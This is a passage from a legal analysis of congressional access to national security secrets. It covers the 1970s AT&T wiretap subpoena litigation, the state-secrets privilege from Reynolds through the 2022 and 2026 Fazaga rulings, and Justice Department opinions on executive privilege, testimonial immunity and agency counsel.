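Leventhal was reluctant to weigh the two sides' interests, for reasons that would still trouble a judge today. The court would have to assess the subcommittee's record of keeping secrets, guess how many other members might ask to see the papers, predict how a leak would affect diplomacy and spying, and judge how much Congress needed the information. He also thought a ruling could distort later bargaining: "A court decision selects a victor, and tends thereafter to tilt the scales."

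He therefore sent the case back for three months of negotiation and suggested a compromise. A few cleared aides would check a sample of the original memoranda, with their notes kept under seal, and the district judge would settle any dispute about whether the edited versions were accurate. The order against AT&T stayed in force, except for letters about wiretaps the FBI itself classified as domestic. The government had never claimed that releasing those letters would be dangerous.

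### The offers of 1977

By then Jimmy Carter had defeated Ford, and the court extended its deadline so the new administration could consider the case. The Justice Department, now under Attorney General Griffin Bell, slowly moved towards the subcommittee's position.

| Date in 1977 | Justice Department's offer | Subcommittee's response |
|---|---|---|
| March 11 | Edited memoranda, with the attorney general checking any disputed classification | Asked for a sample of unedited memoranda and letters as well |
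| March 14 | A judge would privately review disputed memoranda | Refused, because a judge would not know what mattered to the investigation |
| April 12 | A "no strings attached" look at all the edited memoranda for both years | Told the district judge that it would accept a 25 percent sample of the originals |
| May 11 | Ten unedited memoranda for comparison, with a right to substitute others for especially sensitive ones | Rejected the sample as too small and objected to the substitutions |

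The sample would come from 217 memoranda on foreign intelligence wiretaps. Its size mattered because a small random sample can easily miss a few misdescribed memoranda. If officials had misdescribed 22 of the 217, a sample of ten would include at least one about two times in three. If they had misdescribed only five, a sample of ten would include at least one about one time in five, while a 25 percent sample would do so about three times in four.

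The FBI's yearly counts of request letters, 76 for 1972 and 141 for 1975, also add up to 217. This suggests the department had classified every wiretap in those two years as foreign intelligence. If so, Moss's entire inquiry into domestic wiretapping for those years depended on whether the department had classified the wiretaps honestly.

### What the appeals court ordered

The D.C. Circuit issued its second opinion on October 20, 1977. The court now ruled that the courts could decide the dispute and that neither branch had absolute authority over it (Leventhal 1977).

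The president's claim failed because the Constitution divides responsibility for national security between the two branches and leaves much of it unassigned. The House's claim failed because witnesses prosecuted for defying Congress can challenge the subpoena in their defence. Leventhal thought it would be strange to give a hearing to someone who openly defied a committee but deny one to a company that wanted to know its legal duty. He also noted that the Justice Department could have resisted a subpoena for its own copies by citing the 1974 decision on Nixon's tapes.

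Leventhal thought the framers had deliberately left some powers undefined and expected "a spirit of dynamic compromise" to settle the conflicts. He inferred that the two branches have a duty to look for an accommodation that meets the real needs of both. The offers of 1976 and 1977 gave the court a practical way to measure those needs, because they showed which protections the executive branch would give up and what the subcommittee could work without.

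Leventhal then set out a procedure in which the subcommittee's aides would choose ten unedited memoranda at random and compare them with the edited versions. The department could substitute another memorandum only by persuading the district judge, in private, that the original was exceptionally sensitive and the edited version fair. Leventhal expected this to be a "very heavy burden". If the department often made substitutions, the court might enlarge the sample, and if the aides found cheating, it would reconsider how much the subcommittee needed. In the meantime, the subcommittee could work from the edited memoranda.

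The department had also widened its definition of foreign intelligence wiretaps to include people whom foreign agents were trying to recruit, even if they had not agreed to help. Leventhal told the department to identify those cases to Congress.

The government asked the court to keep the subcommittee's lawyers out of any private session with the district judge. The court refused and left the judge free to admit them if necessary, subject to security clearance and limits on what they could tell their clients.

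The two branches later settled, so the court never had to decide what would happen if the procedure failed.

Congress gained a valuable principle from the case but less information than it had demanded. The D.C. Circuit held that a president's judgement about national security does not bind the courts, even though the secrets in this dispute were real and their disclosure could have cost lives. No other appellate decision helps a committee as much. But the court kept its order against releasing the foreign intelligence letters, and sixteen months after the subpoena it was still only arranging for aides to see ten unedited memoranda, the number the Justice Department had already offered. Leventhal based his order largely on the parties' own proposals, so it is hard to tell what he would have ordered if the president had offered nothing. The court would have had less to work with, but the president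 could not easily have claimed to be seeking an accommodation.

### President Trump's financial records

The Supreme Court first decided a dispute over a congressional subpoena for a president's information in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020). Three House committees had subpoenaed an accounting firm and two banks for years of financial records about President Donald Trump, his family and his businesses. Trump did not claim executive privilege, since the records were private.

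That led the Court to reject the "demonstrably critical" test for these records, without deciding whether it was right for privileged ones. It also refused to treat the president like any other citizen. By 7 votes to 2 it sent the cases back to the lower courts, with four considerations for judges to apply. The D.C. Circuit later upheld a narrower version of the subpoena to the accounting firm. The considerations fit official secrets unevenly:

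- *Are the president's papers really necessary?* A committee should look elsewhere if other sources could reasonably supply what it needs. The Court was worried that committees would use a president's private finances as a case study for general laws. With a secret programme, the government is usually the only source, so this consideration would seldom help a president refuse outright. It could still send a committee to the agency that runs the programme before it asks for White House papers.
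- *Is the subpoena broader than it needs to be?* This carries over easily. Moss's subcommittee began with two sample years, which would have helped it under this heading, although its subpoena covered every letter.
- *How good is the evidence of a legislative purpose?* The Court preferred detailed and substantial explanations. A committee should be able to say what law or budget decision it is considering. It will find it harder to explain why a particular secret document matters when it has not seen the document, and a fair judge would allow for that.
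- *How heavy is the burden on the president?* The Court feared that a rival branch could use subpoenas to distract or harass a president personally. An agency's staff would normally collect official files, so the burden would be lighter. The danger of releasing a secret is a different kind of harm, and the Court did not discuss it.

The Court added that other considerations might matter in other cases. National security would be one, so a president's lawyers would probably use *Mazars* to demand a narrow subpoena and cite older cases to justify secrecy. A committee would answer that the Court designed the *Mazars* test for personal papers, and that an agency's files about a public programme are not the president's personal papers.

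### A former president's objection

The next major ruling favored Congress, but the circumstances were unusual. In 2021 the House committee investigating the January 6 attack on the Capitol asked the National Archives for records from Trump's White House. Trump, who had left office, claimed executive privilege. President Joe Biden declined to support the claim for the disputed records, and Trump sued.

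In *Trump v. Thompson*, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the committee in December 2021. It gave great weight to Biden's decision and found that Congress had a strong need for the records. In January 2022 the Supreme Court refused to block their release, and only Justice Clarence Thomas noted his disagreement. The justices relied on the appeals court's conclusion that Trump's claim would have failed even if he had still been president. They declined to decide how much power a former president has over such records.

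Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the tests from *Nixon* and the Senate committee's case apply to a sitting president's claims. His statement suggests that the "demonstrably critical" test would have some support at the Supreme Court, though no other justice joined it. The case shows that a committee can obtain confidential White House communications through the courts. It is weaker evidence about a dispute over secrets, because the sitting president wanted to release these records and nobody claimed that doing so would endanger national security.

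### What a judge would have to decide without precedent

A judge in Washington who received a new dispute would have to follow the telephone company decisions, while judges elsewhere could treat them as persuasive. The judge could therefore reject a president's claim to have the final say. Most of the remaining choices would be new. (Whether a committee may sue an official in the first place is a separate controversy. In 1976 the government brought the suit.)

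The judge would have to choose a standard for secrets that do not reveal presidential advice. The obvious candidate, "demonstrably critical", would fit poorly if a committee wanted a weapon's test results. A more sensible rule, which no court has adopted, would require the committee to show a stronger need as the likely harm from disclosure increases. The committee would then have to show relatively little need to get a programme's total cost, and a great deal to get an informant's name.

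The cases also leave unclear how much courts should defer to the president's estimate of the harm. *Nixon* suggests great deference, while the telephone company decisions suggest some independent scrutiny. In *Reynolds*, the Supreme Court warned that even a judge's private review of the secrets can be too risky. The D.C. Circuit was willing to let a judge read the wiretap memoranda, but in a dispute over more dangerous secrets, the government would probably argue that the judge should rule without seeing them.

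The harm also depends on who receives the secret. A committee asks for access, not publication, so the judge would have to estimate the chance of a leak, a task Leventhal called "delicate and possibly unseemly".

The strength of a committee's demand may depend on the authority behind it. Leventhal thought a subpoena had more force against a national security objection if the full House had voted to support it. Bazelon pointed out that a committee considering impeachment has an express constitutional source for its inquiry. Neither said how much this authority should count when disclosing the document would be truly dangerous.

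If negotiation failed, the judge would face the hardest decision, and could order the release of an edited version, give a few members supervised access, or enforce the subpoena as written. In 1977, the D.C. Circuit used partial access to postpone deciding whether to enforce a subpoena as written. No appellate court has yet ordered a sitting president to give Congress a national security secret in full.

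## Does the state-secrets privilege work against Congress?

In an ordinary lawsuit, the state-secrets privilege protects information more completely than executive privilege does. Once a judge accepts the claim, the information stays out of the case however badly the other side needs it. If a president could make the same claim against a congressional committee, the committee could not overcome it by meeting the "demonstrably critical" test or by any other showing of need. No court appears to have allowed this. Judges developed the privilege mostly with private litigants in mind, and their reasons apply poorly to Congress, though the risk of leaks is a partial exception.

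### The crash at Waycross

The rules come from the Supreme Court's *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). In October 1948 an engine caught fire on a B-29 bomber that was testing secret electronic equipment. The plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing six of the nine crew members and three of the four civilian observers. The observers' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the survivors' statements. The Air Force first objected that its regulations kept such reports internal. It added only later that the plane had been on a "highly secret mission". The trial judge ordered the government to produce the papers so that the court could check them for secrets. When the government refused, the judge treated its negligence as proved and awarded damages.

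The Supreme Court reversed, and set out a procedure that judges still follow:

1. The head of the department that controls the information makes a formal claim, after considering the matter personally. Only the government can claim or waive the privilege, so a contractor can do neither.
2. The judge decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that producing the evidence would expose military matters that should stay secret.
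3. The judge examines the claim more closely if the other side badly needs the evidence. But if the circumstances already show the danger, the judge should not insist on reading the documents, even alone.
4. Once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, even "the most compelling necessity" cannot overcome the privilege.

The widows lost mainly because the Air Force had offered to let them question the surviving crew. The justices thought the crew's testimony would probably have given the widows the evidence they needed. They also thought the report was likely to mention the secret equipment, but they did not read it.

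When a claim of privilege succeeds, the trial often continues without the evidence, and plaintiffs who cannot prove their case without it lose. Judges have also dismissed suits that the government could not defend without revealing secrets. In a few cases the whole subject of the suit is secret, as in *Totten v. United States*, a dispute over a Civil War spying contract. *The State Secrets Sidestep*, an article from the libertarian Cato Institute, treats *Totten* as a separate and extremely narrow rule. It argues that the executive branch has tried, with some success, to blur the distinction between that rule and the state-secrets privilege.

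### What the accident report contained

The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and the daughter of one of the dead observers found it through an internet search in 2000. The report mentioned "secret equipment", but Fisher points out that newspapers had reported the day after the crash that a secret plane was carrying secret equipment on a secret mission. Justice Neil Gorsuch later wrote that the report contained no state secrets, "only convincing proof of governmental negligence".

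The widows had long since settled for 75 percent of their original award. In 2003 one surviving widow and the heirs of the other two went back to court, arguing that Air Force officials had deceived the judges. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the government replied that papers that look trivial today may have been sensitive half a century ago.

The federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected the suit on a narrower ground in *Herring v. United States* (Aldisert 2005). It reasoned that the families had to prove intentional fraud, and that they could not do so if the officials' sworn statements could reasonably be read as true. The secretary of the Air Force had warned against disclosing the airplane's mission or "information concerning its operation or performance". Judge Ruggero Aldisert took "its" to mean the bomber's, so the privilege claim could have covered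 the workings of the B-29 itself as well as the equipment on board. The widows' lawyers had read the sentence that way in the 1950s.

That ruling is weak evidence that the report deserved protection. In a footnote, Aldisert listed details that might have interested a Soviet spy, such as the name of the squadron running the project and the altitude the mission required, but he did not decide whether they were sensitive. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2006. In *Examining the State Secrets Privilege*, Fisher told a hearing on possible legislation that the executive branch had misled the courts in *Reynolds*. Whether or not officials intended to mislead anyone, the Supreme Court in that case accepted their description of a document that no judge had read.

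### The law since 2022

Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, wanted testimony from two former contractors who had designed the CIA's interrogation programme. He wanted to give it to Polish prosecutors who were investigating his treatment at a secret CIA prison. According to news reports and the European Court of Human Rights, the prison was in Poland, but the CIA had never confirmed this.

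In *United States v. Husayn, aka Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the privilege covered the location of a CIA detention site even though the location was widely known. The Court reasoned that confirmation by an insider would remove any doubt and damage the trust that foreign intelligence services need to cooperate with the CIA. It treated testimony by the CIA's former contractors as equivalent to disclosure by the agency itself. Because Zubaydah's case consisted entirely of a request for evidence, six of the nine justices voted to dismiss it.

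The justices disagreed about how closely judges should examine a claim of privilege. The majority wanted a judge to examine the government's reasons first and then consider the other side's need for the evidence. Justice Clarence Thomas would have rejected a request based on a weak need without examining the government's reasons. Justice Brett Kavanaugh called the privilege "absolute, not qualified" and described the first stage of review as undemanding. Gorsuch, in dissent, thought judges should often read the evidence privately. He cited a count of 16 uses of the privilege between 1961 and 1980 and at least 49 between 2001 and 2021. He also cited former officials' estimates that between 50 and 90 percent of classified material does not need to be classified.

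The other 2022 decision, *Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Fazaga*, came from a suit by Muslims in Southern California who accused the FBI of spying on them unlawfully. They argued that a 1978 surveillance statute, which lets judges review some secret material in private, had replaced the privilege. The Supreme Court disagreed, because Congress would need to use clear language to limit the privilege and this statute did not mention it. The Court did not decide whether the privilege comes only from the common law, which judges develop case by case, or also from the Constitution.

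The case then returned to the federal appeals court in San Francisco, which revived some of the claims in December 2024 in Berzon's opinion in *Yassir Fazaga v. FBI* (2024). The Justice Department went back to the Supreme Court, asking in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* whether a judge must use the secret information to decide the merits of a claim before dismissing it. According to Bloomberg Government's *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case* (2026), the government said the appeals court's ruling would significantly undermine the privilege, but that it would settle for having the lower courts reconsider the case. On April 6, 2026, in *Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Fazaga* (2026), the Supreme Court set aside the ruling and told the trial court to reconsider "in light of recent factual developments", which left the petition's question open.

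In March 2025 the Trump administration invoked the state-secrets privilege and refused to give James Boasberg, a federal judge in Washington, details of deportation flights to El Salvador. The claim was unusual because Boasberg wanted the details to find out whether officials had ignored a court order to halt the flights. A congressional committee investigating whether officials had broken the law could get the same response from the officials it was investigating.

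### The case for extending the privilege to Congress

The argument for extending the privilege to Congress begins with the president's constitutional powers. In *El-Masri v. United States* (2007), the federal appeals court in Richmond upheld the dismissal of a suit by Khalid El-Masri, a German citizen who said the CIA had wrongly detained him for months. The court acknowledged that the privilege had developed through the common law, but thought it also served a constitutional purpose because it protects information the president must keep secret to conduct military and foreign affairs. The Justice Department took a similar position in *Fazaga*. The Office of Legal Counsel went further in 1989 by listing state secrets as a component of executive privilege.

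History gives this view some support. *Executive Privilege and the Freedom of Information Act*, a 1976 law review note, suggests that the old evidence rule guided judges as they developed a constitutional privilege for the president. If the rule and the privilege protect the same secrets for the same reason, it may seem odd for a secret to lose its protection when a senator asks for it.

Thomas made a more practical argument in his *Zubaydah* opinion, writing that the executive branch can control its own employees' access to secrets and punish those who mishandle them, but has little control once judges hold the information. It has even less control over Congress, because the Speech or Debate Clause would protect a member who read a secret aloud in a committee hearing. A foreign intelligence service that had been promised silence might also object if the CIA told forty legislators and their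 aides.

### Why the argument falls short

The Supreme Court based its decision in *Reynolds* on a rule of civil procedure, not the Constitution. The rule required parties to produce only material that was "not privileged", and the Court took the meaning of that phrase from the law of evidence. It declined to rule on the government's argument that department heads could withhold any document from a judge if they thought secrecy served the public interest. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *Access to Justice*, a summary of its brief in *Fazaga*, adds that federal judges developed the privilege in the early twentieth century without referring to the Constitution. A congressional committee does not issue subpoenas under the courts' procedural rules, so it can reasonably argue that an exception in those rules does not bind it.

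Even a constitutional privilege need not be absolute against Congress, and the D.C. Circuit rejected an absolute claim in the telephone company case. El-Masri was a private person who, unlike Congress, had no share in governing the armed forces.

Judges' deference to presidents is also a poor guide to what Congress must accept. Fisher argues that it doesn't directly apply to Congress, which has its own powers under Article I. The cases on deference partly support this. In the 1948 airline case later cited in *Nixon*, the Supreme Court left foreign policy to "the political departments of the government, Executive and Legislative". In *Egan*, the security clearance case, it said judges were reluctant to intrude on military affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise".

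The harm from disclosure is also different. Zubaydah wanted to send his evidence to prosecutors abroad, where no American judge could control its use. A committee can hear a witness in a secure room with only cleared staff present, and the testimony would confirm nothing to the public. The Senate Intelligence Committee investigated the same CIA programme and in 2014 published a 683-page report on it, using code names such as "Detention Site Blue" to hide the prisons' locations. The report shows that Congress can study a secret programme in great detail and still protect the facts the government most wants to hide, though it does not prove that the CIA had to cooperate.

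A judge can also finish a trial without the privileged evidence, even if the result is unfair to one side, but Congress has no comparable way to decide on a secret programme's budget.

Thomas's concern about control remains the best argument for the president. It justifies limiting how many people see a document and where they read it, but not withholding the document regardless of the need Congress shows.

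### If the committee sues

The privilege could still reach Congress indirectly. A committee that asks a judge to enforce its subpoena becomes a party to a lawsuit, where the rules of evidence do apply. The government could then argue that it was keeping the secret from the court.

Suppose a committee sues the secretary of defense for a test report on a secret weapon. The judge wants to read the report to check whether disclosing it would be as dangerous as the secretary says. The secretary files a formal claim of privilege and adds that even letting the judge read it in private would be too risky. The government could then ask the judge to dismiss the case, citing *Zubaydah* to argue that a suit seeking only a secret document cannot survive a successful claim of privilege. It could also argue that it cannot defend itself because explaining the danger would reveal the secret. That second argument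 depends on a question the Supreme Court left open in *Fazaga*. Dismissal on either ground would leave the report with the secretary, so the president would win without any judge having weighed Congress's need for it.

The committee's best answer is that the judge should treat disclosing the report to the court and disclosing it to the committee as separate questions. The privilege may keep the report out of the court's files, but the committee can prove its authority and its need without it, using budget requests, unclassified testimony and a vote of its chamber. The constitutional question in the case is whether the secretary must then deliver the report to a secure room in the Capitol. A judge who used a rule of evidence to decide that question would be assuming that the president was right.

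That answer leaves the judge to estimate the danger without seeing the document, and *Reynolds* shows that such an estimate can be badly wrong. But *Reynolds* also allows closer scrutiny when the need is strong, and a committee overseeing a programme that nobody else can examine should usually be able to show a strong need. The D.C. Circuit was willing to allow a private reading in 1977, and Gorsuch lists other methods that judges have used in secrecy cases, including unclassified summaries and outside experts with security clearances.

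Who brought the suit might also matter. In *Reynolds*, the Supreme Court noted that prosecutors who withhold evidence a defendant needs may have to let the defendant go free. The Court refused to apply that rule to the widows' case because the government was the defendant. In the telephone company case, the executive branch was the plaintiff. If it sued again to stop a company from obeying a subpoena, the committee could argue that the government should have to show the judge its evidence or drop the suit. The comparison is imperfect because the criminal rule exists to protect people from unfair punishment.

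No court appears to have ruled on any of these arguments in a committee's suit. Under *Reynolds*, the privilege "belongs to the Government", but judges have not had to decide who may invoke it when both sides of the case are branches of that government.

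## What does the Justice Department say the president may withhold?

Courts have settled few of these questions, so officials usually follow the Justice Department's legal opinions. The department says a president may withhold from Congress national security and diplomatic secrets, advice to the president, debate inside agencies, legal advice and law enforcement files. A committee can overcome the privilege only by showing a specific and critical need. The department's lawyers have also approved several ways to refuse a committee before the president has made a final claim of privilege, or any claim.

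### How an opinion becomes doctrine

The White House counsel or an agency usually starts by sending the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) a question, often with a committee's deadline approaching. OLC answers in a written opinion, which agencies follow and OLC cites when the question comes up again. For example, *Testimonial Immunity Before Congress of the Former Counsel to the President* (2019) advised that Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, did not have to obey a subpoena to testify. OLC counted more than a dozen occasions, over eight administrations, on which it had taken the same view of presidential advisers. Only one court had ruled on the question by then, and it had disagreed with OLC.

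This habit can keep a doubtful claim in use. In April 2026, OLC concluded that the Presidential Records Act, which requires presidents to preserve their official papers, is unconstitutional. According to The Standing's *DOJ opinion declares Presidential Records Act unconstitutional* (2026), District Judge John Bates found on May 20 that the act is "likely constitutional" and that OLC had misread Supreme Court precedent. His preliminary order required most White House staff to comply with the act. In August, OLC still cited the April opinion for its history of presidential refusals, in *Applicability of Executive Privilege to Presidential Communications with Private Advisers* (Office of Legal Counsel, 2026). OLC also wrote that the House had accepted the "wisdom" of Washington's refusal to hand over the Jay Treaty papers, but the House had answered Washington with two resolutions asserting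 its own rights.

Few people outside the executive branch defer to these opinions. *OLC's Strange Opinion on Private Advisers*, published by Executive Functions, says that neither party in Congress cares what the president's lawyers think about privilege. Republican-led Houses held attorneys general from both the Obama and Biden administrations in contempt despite Justice Department opinions supporting them. But the opinions bind executive branch officials and protect those who refuse congressional demands for information. Since 1984, for instance, OLC has maintained that the criminal contempt statute does not apply to an official who follows a president's claim of privilege.

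### Oversight as the weaker need

Legal conservatives in Ronald Reagan's administration wanted to revive the president's power to claim privilege, according to Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *American Constitutionalism*. In an early dispute, a House subcommittee investigating the effect of Canadian energy policy on American companies subpoenaed documents from the Interior Department. The department was deciding whether Canadian law gave American investors rights similar enough for Canadians to keep owning shares in mineral leases on federal land. It had already supplied 143 documents, and it then released 31 more and gave the subcommittee a list of another 31 that it was withholding.

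Attorney General William French Smith advised Reagan to claim privilege over the rest, in the Justice Department's *Assertion of Executive Privilege in Response to a Congressional Subpoena* (1981). He laid down two rules that later opinions repeat. First, Congress's interest in general oversight is "considerably weaker" than its interest when considering a particular bill, because a committee with a bill can say what it needs to know. Second, a committee should almost never receive internal advice about a decision that officials have not yet made, because members could use it to take part in the decision. Smith added that each branch must make "a principled effort" to meet the other's legitimate needs, and he thought Interior had done so and the subcommittee had not.

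The first rule has some support in the 1974 decision on Nixon's tapes, in which the D.C. Circuit asked which legislative decision depended on the recordings. But the rule puts committees at a disadvantage when they know least, because members often have to find out what a department is doing before they can tell whether a new law is necessary. The Supreme Court upheld the Senate's Teapot Dome inquiry without requiring a bill. Smith also applied the rule strictly. He acknowledged in a footnote that three bills to amend the leasing law were before the full committee, but he gave them little weight because the subcommittee had not cited them and he thought the documents had little to do with the bills.

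A committee can partly avoid the problem by naming a bill it needs the information for. This should be easy when a programme needs money every year, because the committee can ask for what it must know to approve the next budget. The second rule would still protect much of the internal advice, but not test results or records of what officials had already done.

### Only the president may claim it

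In November 1982 Reagan sent department heads a memorandum on handling requests from Congress. *Congressional Requests for Confidential Executive Branch Information* (1989), from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), summarises it. William Barr wrote the paper as head of OLC and later served twice as attorney general.

Reagan told agencies to comply as fully as the law allowed and to reserve executive privilege for "the most compelling circumstances". An agency that saw a substantial question of privilege had to consult the attorney general through OLC. Only the president could authorise a claim, after hearing from the agency head, the attorney general and the White House counsel. According to Barr, a committee normally starts by asking informally, the agency supplies most of what it wants, and the two sides negotiate over the rest. If talks fail, the committee issues a subpoena. No one needs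 to ask the president for a decision before that point.

These procedures stop an agency head from claiming the privilege to avoid embarrassment. But Barr wrote that officials need to claim it formally only in response to a lawful subpoena, and that when they answer an ordinary request they are "not necessarily bound by the limits of executive privilege". An agency can therefore turn down a committee's letter for reasons that would not justify a claim of privilege. This hurts members of the minority party most, because they can rarely issue subpoenas.

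Barr also gave the fullest argument for keeping agency debates from Congress. In *Nixon*, the Supreme Court had not expected rare criminal subpoenas to make advisers less candid. Barr argued that Congress, by contrast, asks for internal advice constantly, investigates widely, and is often trying to overturn the decision that the advice concerns. Officials would have good reason to write less frankly if they expected Congress to read their advice.

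That is a sensible point about human behaviour, but the legal support for it is weaker. Barr was defending protection for advice that may never reach a president, yet he relied mainly on two cases about a president's own conversations. He also cited the footnote in *Nixon* about congressional demands as evidence that the Supreme Court "has assumed" some protection against Congress, although the justices had left that question open there.

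### The Haiti papers

The department made a broader claim about foreign affairs in 1996. The House International Relations Committee had subpoenaed National Security Council documents on Haiti to learn about the Clinton administration's policy on human rights abuses there and what officials had known about death squads. The documents included records of talks with Haiti's leaders, memoranda to the president and vice president, and the council's internal deliberations. The White House proposed to withhold all but four of them.

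Attorney General Janet Reno approved the claim in the Justice Department's *Assertion of Executive Privilege for Documents Concerning Conduct of Foreign Affairs* (1996), one day after the date of the committee chairman's letter explaining the committee's reasons. She wrote that the conduct of foreign affairs is "an exclusive prerogative of the executive branch", so it was doubtful that Congress could investigate the subject at all. She conceded that the law on this was unresolved. But she thought that even if Congress could investigate, its need would count for less than a need connected with legislation, and no court would find the documents "demonstrably critical" to the committee's work. She also quoted a 1969 memorandum co-written by William Rehnquist, a future chief justice who then headed OLC. It claimed that a president may withhold information on foreign relations or national security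 whenever the president judges that disclosure would harm the public interest.

Presidents would rely on this reasoning to withhold most military or intelligence secrets, but parts of it are weak. Reno relied on Marshall's "sole organ" phrase and the 1948 airline case, neither of which excludes Congress from foreign policy. She did not mention the telephone company case, in which the court rejected the executive branch's claim to the final say.

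Reno had a better argument for withholding the records of conversations with Haiti's leaders, because foreign governments expect confidentiality and judges have traditionally respected it. The argument is weaker for withholding what American officials knew about killings in Haiti, since Congress could increase, restrict or end aid to the country.

### Refusing without a final claim

A president who formally claims privilege takes responsibility for the refusal and gives a court a decision to review. Presidents often avoid this because Reagan's procedures put the claim last. Before that step, an agency can spend months consulting other departments, offering summaries and asking the committee to narrow its request. Some of this is ordinary accommodation, and the Congressional Research Service finds that disputes typically end in compromise without a claim. But each House of Representatives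 lasts only two years, so delay can serve the same purpose as a refusal.

If the committee sets a deadline, the president can make a "protective" assertion, a temporary claim over a whole set of documents. In an early example from May 1996, included in the Knight Institute's collection *The OLC's Opinions*, a House committee wanted records from the White House Counsel's Office. OLC advised that President Clinton could claim privilege over everything his staff were withholding while he decided, with the attorney general's advice, which documents warranted "a conclusive claim".

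A protective assertion is reasonable when a committee allows only a few days to sort through thousands of pages. But it reverses the order Reagan prescribed, in which careful review comes before the claim. The president gets the benefit of the privilege immediately, without having identified any document that qualifies for it. A committee that accepts a protective assertion should therefore ask for a date by which the review will end.

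### Advisers who need not appear

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) has also advised that Congress cannot make a president's closest advisers testify at all. *Immunity of the Former Counsel to the President From Compelled Congressional Testimony* (2007) concerned Harriet Miers, a former White House counsel whom the House Judiciary Committee wanted to question about the removal of several federal prosecutors. OLC reasoned that Congress cannot summon the president, because the two branches are equal, and that it cannot summon a senior adviser either, because presidents cannot do their work alone and the adviser acts as the president's "alter ego". OLC also concluded that the protection continues after the adviser leaves and that Congress cannot overcome it, however much it needs the testimony.

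In McGahn's case, OLC added that publishing the information does not end the immunity. The committee wanted to ask about events in the special counsel's report on Russian interference in the 2016 election, most of which was already public. OLC answered that the immunity protects the president's independence as well as particular secrets.

The immunity covers the president's regular advisers but not department heads, who hold offices Congress created and do testify. A committee investigating a secret weapon could call the secretary of defense but not, in OLC's view, the national security adviser. Presidents sometimes offer a substitute for testimony at a hearing. In 1980 Jimmy Carter told his deputy national security adviser, David Aaron, not to testify to a House subcommittee about leaks to the *Washington Post*, but the White House supplied his sworn statement and offered to let the subcommittee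 question him under oath outside a hearing.

OLC argues that an adviser facing hostile questions might reveal a secret by accident, or might hesitate to claim privilege repeatedly for fear of looking evasive. It adds that such a hearing would achieve little, since the adviser would decline to answer most questions. These are good reasons to let a witness consult a lawyer and refuse particular questions, but they don't explain why the witness need not turn up. In 1982 the Supreme Court rejected the "alter ego" argument when presidential aides used it to seek complete immunity from lawsuits for damages. OLC responds that a judge in a lawsuit is neutral, while a committee is a party to the dispute it is investigating.

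Bates ruled against the immunity in Miers's case in 2008, but the parties settled before an appeals court could decide. Judge Ketanji Brown Jackson, then a trial judge, also ruled against it in McGahn's case in November 2019. The historical support is also weaker than OLC suggests. Point of Order's *OLC’s Law Office History of Testimonial Immunity* (2019) reports that OLC identified only six times before Nixon's presidency when White House officials attempted to refuse to testify. Rehnquist, who first set out the legal theory in 1971, described the early practice as inconclusive and at times inconsistent.

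### Depositions without the agency's lawyer

OLC has also said that any employee who might be asked about privileged matters may stay away if the committee bars the agency's lawyers. In April 2019 the House Oversight Committee subpoenaed two officials for depositions, which are sworn interviews usually held in private. John Gore of the Justice Department had worked on a plan to ask about citizenship in the census, and Carl Kline had run the White House office that handled security clearances. The committee's rules let each man bring a personal lawyer but excluded lawyers for the agencies under investigation.

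The Office of Legal Counsel's *Attempted Exclusion of Agency Counsel from Congressional Depositions of Agency Employees* (2019) declared subpoenas invalid and unenforceable if they require agency employees to testify without agency counsel. OLC argued that a president must be able to control privileged information and supervise what employees tell Congress. It said an employee might not recognise a privileged question, and a personal lawyer has no duty to protect the government. OLC had relied on the same principle of presidential control in 1998 to oppose giving intelligence whistleblowers a right to take secrets to Congress on their own.

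The committee replied that the Constitution lets each chamber make its own rules, and that this rule had been in place for more than a decade. It also offered the agency's lawyers a separate room where witnesses could consult them during breaks. OLC rejected the offer because a witness would have to notice the problem before consulting them. Kline eventually gave a voluntary interview with a White House lawyer present, and declined to discuss some matters on that lawyer's instructions.

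The concern about accidental disclosure is fair, especially with classified programmes. But an agency lawyer can tell the witness's superiors everything the witness reveals, which could silence an employee who has seen misconduct. A critic in Lawfare wrote that the claim by the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) rests on "nothing but OLC's say-so", and that OLC had not shown that government lawyers have a recognised right to attend when federal employees testify in court. In November 2019 OLC extended its rule to the House's impeachment inquiry into President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although Washington and Polk had both treated Congress's claim to information as strongest in an impeachment.

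### The White House approval rule of November 2026

In a memorandum on November 16, 2026, White House Counsel Will Scharf told every executive agency to get permission from his office and the White House legislative affairs office before letting any employee testify to Congress. Caputo (2026), in *White House requires signoff before staffers testify to Congress*, linked the memorandum to the investigations Democrats have promised to conduct when they take control of both chambers in January. Scharf described the rule as an established consultation process, and a White House official said it would ensure that the administration respected reasonable requests.

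Earlier rules of this kind covered fewer people. In 2020 the White House required members of its coronavirus task force to get the chief of staff's approval before testifying, the AP reported. In October 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Pentagon staff to get approval before giving Congress any information, Axios reported in *Hegseth* (2025). The Department of War (2025) ordered an accompanying review, which called for a list of every office that had given members of Congress "read-ons", the formal briefings that admit people to restricted programmes.

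Under Reagan's procedures, an agency consulted the Justice Department when a request raised a substantial question of privilege. Scharf's rule applies to every appearance, including one about unclassified facts. It gives the White House a chance to stop testimony without identifying a secret or having the president claim privilege. But the rule is an instruction to employees, so it does not cancel a committee's subpoena.

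Scharf's standard for approval is also likely to cause disputes. In a November 9 letter to Representative Robert Garcia, who will chair the House Oversight Committee, he insisted that investigations must serve a legitimate legislative purpose and warned that some "may cross the line into blatant criminality". Vladeck (2026), in *Congressional Oversight Isn’t a Crime*, called such threats offensive and empty. Committees do need a legislative purpose, but the new rule lets the president's own lawyer decide that an investigation of the president is not legitimate and stop the witnesses from testifying.

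### The executive as judge of its own case

Critics mainly object that the executive branch has written the rules for disputes in which it is a party. OLC decides what Congress needs, how much harm disclosure would cause and whether a subpoena is valid, and then cites its decision as precedent. Shaub's test of concrete, identifiable harm would rule out most of these devices, because officials can use them without finding that disclosing any document would be harmful. Fisher's *The Politics of Executive Privilege* shows that cabinet secretaries facing contempt have often settled by giving Congress access to the documents. They would have had less reason to do so if the privilege were as strong as OLC maintains.

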